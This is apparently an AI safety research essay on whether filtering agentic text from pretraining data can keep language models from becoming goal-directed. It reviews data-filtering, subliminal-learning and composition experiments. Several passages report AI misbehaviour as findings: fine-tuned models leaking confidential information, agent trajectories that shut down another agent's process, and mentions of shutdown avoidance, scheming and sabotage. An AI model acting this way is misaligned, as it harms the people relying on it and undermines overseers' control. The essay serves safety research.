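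The method leaked less in larger models, though the largest in that test had only 64 million parameters. It could suit agentic content because it tolerates missed examples. However, Spanish has its own words, and planning may be much harder for the model to separate from everything else people write about.

### Two filters that reduced dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* reports the strongest success. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more specialised and instructional text. Its strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage. Shilov and colleagues put the filter's precision at 44% and its recall at 98%.

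When the filtered models judged possible answers one at a time, they did no better than guessing on questions about biological threats. Their general knowledge showed no noticeable decline. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted this, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training them on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

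Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter also had high recall, but its effect seemed to disappear almost immediately. Their largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model after training on only 0.10 million tokens of them, which took two or three steps.

The different tests probably explain much of this contrast. In the next smaller model, with 521 million parameters, predictions of medical papers recovered after 0.12 million tokens, but predictions of correct answers to medical questions didn't improve. The model had apparently learned how medical papers are written without learning much medicine. Testing only whether a model predicts agent logs well could mislead a developer in the same way, because the model might quickly learn the layout of a log and still be unable to choose a sensible next command.

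Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and drew on a larger pool of documents to keep the amount of training data the same. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its lead over chance.

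The missed documents may account for part of the other two thirds, but test-taking tricks may too. *Deep Ignorance* used questions from the same benchmark and found that always choosing the longest answer to the biology questions gave 46% accuracy. It therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier with a higher test score doesn't always make a better filter. They compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. A large prompted model had the highest F1, at 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model they eventually used. But when they added the large model as a second filtering step, the score for harmful knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages were too different from the model-written test documents. So a developer choosing an agentic-content filter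 can't rely on test scores alone, and has to train models on the filtered text and compare them.

### What a model can get from its prompt

Even a filter with perfect recall wouldn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, with and without the abstracts. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. An extra round of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held up when the model was both given the abstract and fine-tuned on related text.

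For agentic content, the equivalent would be a prompt containing a worked example, such as a record of another agent booking a flight, with a request to book a different one. Booking the second flight would mean adapting to sold-out seats and unexpected error messages, whereas answering a question from an abstract takes only reading, so the open-book test doesn't show how much agentic ability a prompt could restore. It does show that a model can lack dangerous knowledge and keep the general ability to use whatever it reads. An agentic-content filter would have to weaken that ability, among others.

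### Would filtering work as well on goals?

One reason to doubt that filtering would be similarly successful here is that the relevant text is so widely spread. Suppose a filter has a 95% chance of catching each document, independently of the others. If a dangerous fact appears in three documents, there is an 86% chance that the filter catches all of them. If it appears in 100, the chance is less than 1%. A behavior as common as trying another option after the first one fails may appear in a billion documents, and the filter would miss about 50 million of them.

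Similarly, Ruis and colleagues found that their models relied less on any single document for reasoning questions than for factual ones. For factual questions, whether a random sample of the training data contained a highly influential document also depended more on luck. A random residual could therefore easily lack the page that states a particular fact, but would probably still contain plenty of text that teaches a general method. Their reasoning questions were simple mathematics, though, and planning may depend on different text.

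*Deep Ignorance* draws a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies. It compares its results with those of two projects that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, models trained on the filtered text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered text. The paper suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for tendencies, such as trying to comply with a harmful request, which don't require such knowledge. If so, a filter might stop a model from learning a specific hacking technique but not from developing a tendency to avoid shutdown.

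The evidence from Tice and colleagues complicates that picture, because filtering out discussion of AI made their model less likely to choose misaligned actions. Adding documents about misaligned AIs, at about 1% of the tokens, had the opposite effect and raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could scheme, deceive people or sabotage its work. They expect this might make models both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined towards it, but they haven't tested the idea, and it would leave nearly all human goal-directed text in place.

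Filtering could also be easier when the relevant text is widely spread. If each demonstration contributes only a little, no single missed document can restore the ability, and a model that sees 5% of them may learn much less than one that sees them all. A single missed recipe for a toxin, however, can contain everything the filter was meant to remove. Whether this helps depends on how quickly a model stops benefiting from more demonstrations. If the first 50 billion tokens teach most of what the full trillion would, removing the other 950 billion achieves little.

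The agentic text that remains also wouldn't be a random sample, because a filter can miss whole formats. If it missed every shell log, the model would see fewer negotiations but would still learn as much about operating a computer as it would without the filter.

### A few demonstrations after pretraining

Some post-training results make even a small remainder look dangerous. *LIMI* (2025) describes a model that trained on 78 demonstrations, scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of agentic tasks, and beat models trained on up to 128 times as many examples. *LIMI* concludes that carefully chosen demonstrations matter more than large amounts of data.

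*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) studies a model that lost its agentic skills when its developers trained it on 1.79 million examples of formal mathematics. After that training, it never made a correctly formed tool call. Training it on only 100 records of an agent at work restored its general ability to call tools to 94% of the original model's level. However, when none of the available tools was relevant, the retrained model recognised this only 22% of the time, compared with 80% for the original.

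Neither result shows that 78 or 100 demonstrations can turn a model with no agentic skill into an agent. Both models had presumably seen a huge number of ordinary demonstrations during pretraining, and *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* argues that the mathematics training had suppressed the skill without destroying it. A few examples then restored it. They could also bring out the skill in a filtered model that had already learned it from the residual, but 100 demonstrations should do much less if the model had learned very little of it.

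### The missing experiment

That difference could be measured, but nobody appears to have removed agentic text from pretraining data and then tested a model's agentic ability. In the nearest work, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tests checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model from five stages of pretraining. Agent trajectories first appear in the third stage's data, but that stage also gives the model a much longer context window, so either change could explain an improvement there. The first two stages include general pretraining text, which presumably contains many human demonstrations, so even those checkpoints don't show what a model would be like without such demonstrations.

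A direct test would need at least three models trained on equal amounts of text. The first would train on the original corpus, the second on the corpus with demonstrations removed, and the third on the corpus with the same amount of text removed at random from the same formats and topics. The third is needed because removing a tenth of all blogs and forums could weaken a model whether or not those pages contain demonstrations. To measure the effect of the remainder, the developer could train more models with 1%, 5% and 20% of the demonstrations put back, as Shilov and colleagues did with Spanish.

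The developer would then test each model before and after the same 100 demonstrations, separately measuring its ability to complete tasks and its tendency to pursue goals that nobody gave it. Repeating the whole experiment at several model sizes would show whether larger models make better use of the residual, as they did with translation. The experiment would be expensive because the models must be large enough to complete some tasks when trained on unfiltered text.

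## Can a model learn goal-directedness that no single document shows?

A model might learn to pursue goals even after a filter has removed every document that shows someone pursuing one. A classifier scores each document separately, but the model learns from all of them together and can pick up a pattern that none of them contains. In the corridor example, a single step is no evidence of an agent, but ten steps in the same direction are strong evidence. If ten web pages each recorded one of those steps, no page would contain evidence of an agent for a classifier to detect.

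Nobody appears to have tested this with agentic text. The evidence comes from experiments in which models learned other things that no single training example showed.

### Recombining aimless behaviour

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a small GPT model on random walks through a network of 20 points with one-way links between them. The 1,000 walks had ten steps each and no destination. They chose one point as the goal and labelled every point in every walk with its "return", which is minus the number of steps left before the walk reaches the goal. To get a short route, they had the trained model favour high returns.

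A smaller network shows how this can work. Its links are A→B, B→C, C→D, D→G, E→B and B→G, and the goal is G. The training data contains two walks.

| Points visited | Return at each point |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, G | −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 |
| E, B, G | −2, −1, 0 |

The shortest route from A is A, B, G, which appears in neither walk. To find it, the model has to combine the start of the walk from A with the end of the walk from E.

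Suppose that the model considers only its current position. At B, it has seen a return of −3 once, followed by a move to C, and a return of −1 once, followed by a move to G. It therefore gives each a probability of 0.5. Chen and colleagues multiply the model's probability for each return by (T + 1 − k)¹⁰, where k is the number of steps left and T is the maximum length of a walk. With T = 10, this gives

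P(one step left) = 0.5 · 10¹⁰ / (0.5 · 10¹⁰ + 0.5 · 8¹⁰) ≈ 0.90

So the model takes the shortcut about 90% of the time.

The real model's input also includes the route so far. If it has assigned A a return of −4, that is good evidence for a return of −3 at B, which makes two walks harder to combine. In the experiment, the model's routes were nearly as short as the best possible ones, but only 15.8% were new combinations, and the rest were segments of a training walk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this joining of trajectories "the central limitation" of the method.

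Results from three simulated walking robots also suggest that the method mostly picks out good behaviour already in the data. When all the data came from one mediocre controller, the model and plain imitation both averaged 61.4, on a scale where an expert scores 100. When the data came from the learning history of an agent that had reached that mediocre level, the model averaged 62.0 and plain imitation averaged 22.9.

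An agentic-content filter would keep all the random walks, because a coin-flipping device explains them well. The goal came from the researchers, who added the returns and the preference for short routes. A model trained on the walks alone would produce more random walks. The experiment therefore shows how the ability to pursue a goal could survive filtering, but not how a tendency to pursue one could. Web text has rough equivalents of the returns, such as the result at the end of a game record or the "solved" label on a forum thread, and a user's prompt could supply the target.

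### Inferring a pattern across documents

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and places identified only by code names, such as "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no training example said so, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from it. After about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, the models named the right city 56% of the time. When asked about food from the hidden city, they gave the correct answer a probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighbouring countries. Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them essentially failed, at least when the model had to answer without step-by-step reasoning.

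Another of their tasks used coin flips, which individually reveal almost nothing about a coin's bias. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The researchers trained each model on flips of one of these coins and then asked it about the bias. They could identify the coin from the probabilities in the answers for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

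Evidence of a goal could be scattered across documents in the same way. Suppose a hundred short reviews each mention that the same landlord kept a deposit, one because of a stain and another because of a lost key. Each review records one choice by the landlord, so none has the two that the narrow definition requires. A model trained on all the reviews could infer that he looks for excuses to keep deposits, but it can know about his goal without adopting it.

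Some evidence suggests that models can turn descriptions into behaviour. *Connecting the Dots* cites an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of chatbots, such as "Pangolin AI responds in German". The models then behaved as described without having seen an example. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites the reverse result, in which models could describe behaviour they had learned from training examples. The Berglund result is more worrying because a filter for demonstrations would leave plenty of depictions in the corpus. Still, answering in German is a simple habit that the models already had the skill for.

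Treutlein and colleagues also built their datasets to reveal particular facts, and the models did poorly on harder tasks. When the examples came from an unnamed mixture of two arithmetic functions, the models identified the pair more often than chance, but not reliably. The researchers thought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Both are far weaker than the models of 2026, however, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared.

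### Composing safe parts

An experiment on image generators comes closest to testing what a model learns when its data contains nothing a filter would flag. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of model on different sets of captioned images. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit violence, nudity or other unsafe content, and used a classifier to count the unsafe images.

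| Training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered, with 1.2% labelled unsafe | 20.6% |
| Safe according to one classifier | 16.6% |
| Safe according to all four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Images from the real web, safe according to one classifier | 23.1% |
| Safe according to one classifier, with a safety-trained text encoder | 9.6% |

Most of the images in these sets were synthetic, which is why the researchers also tried real ones.

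Unsafe images that the first classifier missed explain little of the remaining rate. At least two of the other three classifiers labelled only 1.0% of the images it had passed as unsafe. Including the 1.2% of images labelled unsafe added about four points to the rate, so a missed 1% might account for roughly three. The rate also fell by about three points when the researchers removed every image that any of the four classifiers had flagged.

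Friedrich and colleagues infer, but did not directly observe, that the model composes unsafe images from safe parts. For example, it could learn about knives from pictures of kitchens and about sleeping people from pictures of bedrooms, then combine them. Part of the explanation is the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers and which other developers had already trained on other data. Replacing it with one trained to avoid unsafe concepts lowered the rate of unsafe images to 9.6%. A language model trained from scratch on filtered text has no component trained on other data, so it might retain less of what the filter targets.

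On the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of the outputs were unsafe, whatever the training data. The equivalent for agentic content would be a model that can pursue a goal when someone asks but doesn't do so otherwise. Such a model could still learn the components of goal pursuit after filtering, because filtering by the narrow definition leaves statements of goals, single choices and instructions in the data. A model that has read what people want from a router and how to reset one might combine the two to attempt a repair. But combining such components into a long series of planned steps could be much harder than assembling a picture.

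The experiment also gives some evidence that, when the length of training is fixed, the share of missed documents in the corpus matters more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to a rate of 20.6% in a set of 7.94 million images and 26.2% in a set of one million. This result differs from those of the data poisoning experiments that Shilov and colleagues cite.

### Traces of the model that wrote the text

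Text from a language model can pass on that model's traits even when the text seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with some trait produce unrelated data, such as number sequences, and trained a "student" model on it (described in Dixit, 2026, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*). The student acquired the trait if both models had started from the same base model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show related traits too. Dixit also cites an experiment in which a teacher given a trait in its prompt passed it on to other families of models, even after the researchers had paraphrased the whole dataset.

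Dixit tested whether something similar happens with agent trajectories. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 trajectories in which an AI agent completes an ordinary task but harms others along the way, for example by shutting down another agent's process. Gemini also produced a second dataset by removing the harmful steps from these trajectories, and a third by writing harmless trajectories from scratch. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset and ran the resulting models 1,000 times in a scenario where they could leak confidential information.

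| Fine-tuning data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless trajectories by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful trajectories with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful trajectories | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. But Gemini's harmless trajectories also raised the rate by 10.9 points, more than half of the 20.3-point increase from the harmful ones. Dixit attributes the remaining 9.4 points to a harmful disposition spread through the whole trajectory.

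There may be a simpler explanation for part of that gap. When removing harmful steps, Gemini had instructions to leave the system prompt, which listed the agent's tools, unchanged. Its instructions for the harmful trajectories had also included a request for resource-monitoring tools, which was absent from the instructions for the harmless ones. The filtered trajectories therefore probably still listed tools that the harmless ones lacked. Dixit found no suspicious tool names and suggests renaming the tools in a future experiment, which would help settle the question. The results also come from one student model and one version of the scenario.

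A filter for agentic content would avoid this problem if it deleted whole trajectories, since even the harmless ones record an agent's choices. Subliminal learning is harder to filter out because a list of numbers isn't agentic under any reasonable definition. The effect may not apply to pages that people wrote, because these experiments all used text from language models. It could matter more as the web fills with such text, or if a model rewrites the corpus, as epistemic contextualization might require.

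### Are agents too rare to appear by accident?

None of these experiments shows a goal arising from filtered human text. In each one, researchers supplied a target, asked for the unwanted output, built the data around a hidden fact, or used text from another model. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, gives a general reason to doubt that a goal would arise by accident. He argues that a model can predict agents accurately without being an agent, and that agents make up a tiny share of all possible predictors.

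His example is the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player must make 100 such moves to win, random play succeeds with probability

0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰

or about one in 2⁶⁶⁴. Bengio uses the exponent, 664 bits, as a measure of agency. The more precisely a system has to choose its actions to reach a goal, the higher its score and the smaller the share of predictors that would do so.

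Bengio and colleagues develop this into a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with a safety check on its outputs, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. C is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase that share. R might be very small. In one example, a predictor vets a mental-health chatbot's replies and must wrongly approve 100 of them for each of 100 users to cause the harm. If 1% of predictors would make any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

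The weak point is C, because training doesn't pick predictors at random. Go programs learn strategies that random play would almost never find. Bengio and colleagues would reply that such programs are rewarded for winning, whereas their design never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Without that reward, they argue, nothing in training should favour dangerous predictors, so C should be small. But they assume this in their proof, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

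Training by imitation can also find a rare strategy without rewarding success. Zhang and colleagues' chess models learned only to predict people's moves but played far better than a random player. The Scientist AI design tries to avoid this by changing how the training data represents what people write. A filter would try to do the same by deleting demonstrations, so the argument from rarity applies to an ordinary next-token predictor only if the remaining text doesn't lead it towards agency in some other way.

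A model may also learn one general disposition more easily than many narrow ones. Dixit cites experiments by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on insecure code made models misbehave on prompts unrelated to coding. Soligo and colleagues later found that general misbehaviour was easier to learn, and more stable, than misbehaviour limited to one subject. These results show that a model can learn a broader tendency than its examples contain, but insecure code is harmful material, so they don't show that harmless text would have a similar effect.

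### Testing a whole corpus

A developer can't check every combination of documents, since a billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. They could group documents that are likely to concern the same actor, such as one person's forum posts or one project's commit messages, and label each group as if it were a single document. This would detect the landlord example if the reviews named him, but not the random walks, which show no goal however many an annotator reads.

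A developer could measure how well a model connects documents by planting a hidden pattern in its training data. For example, they could invent a woman who wants to buy a particular field and write 200 documents that each record one of her choices. After training, they would ask the model what she wants and have it predict her next choice. For comparison, they would train a second model on similar documents in which her choices were random. They would need a separate test of whether the model's own choices had changed, because a model can learn what the woman wants without becoming goal-directed itself.

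Friedrich and colleagues' method could also work for text. A developer would train models on increasingly strictly filtered text and measure how readily each one pursues goals. If this tendency fell towards zero as the filter became stricter, the cause was probably documents that the looser filters missed. If it levelled off, the models must be learning it from text that the filter keeps, though the test wouldn't show how. The developer could then give each person a different random name in every document, making it harder to connect documents about the same person, and see whether the result changed.

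Bengio and colleagues suggest training many models from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous models are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The result of any such search depends on which behaviour the developer tests. Dixit's models leaked information in up to a quarter of runs but never schemed in a separate set of scenarios, so a developer who used only those scenarios would have found nothing wrong.
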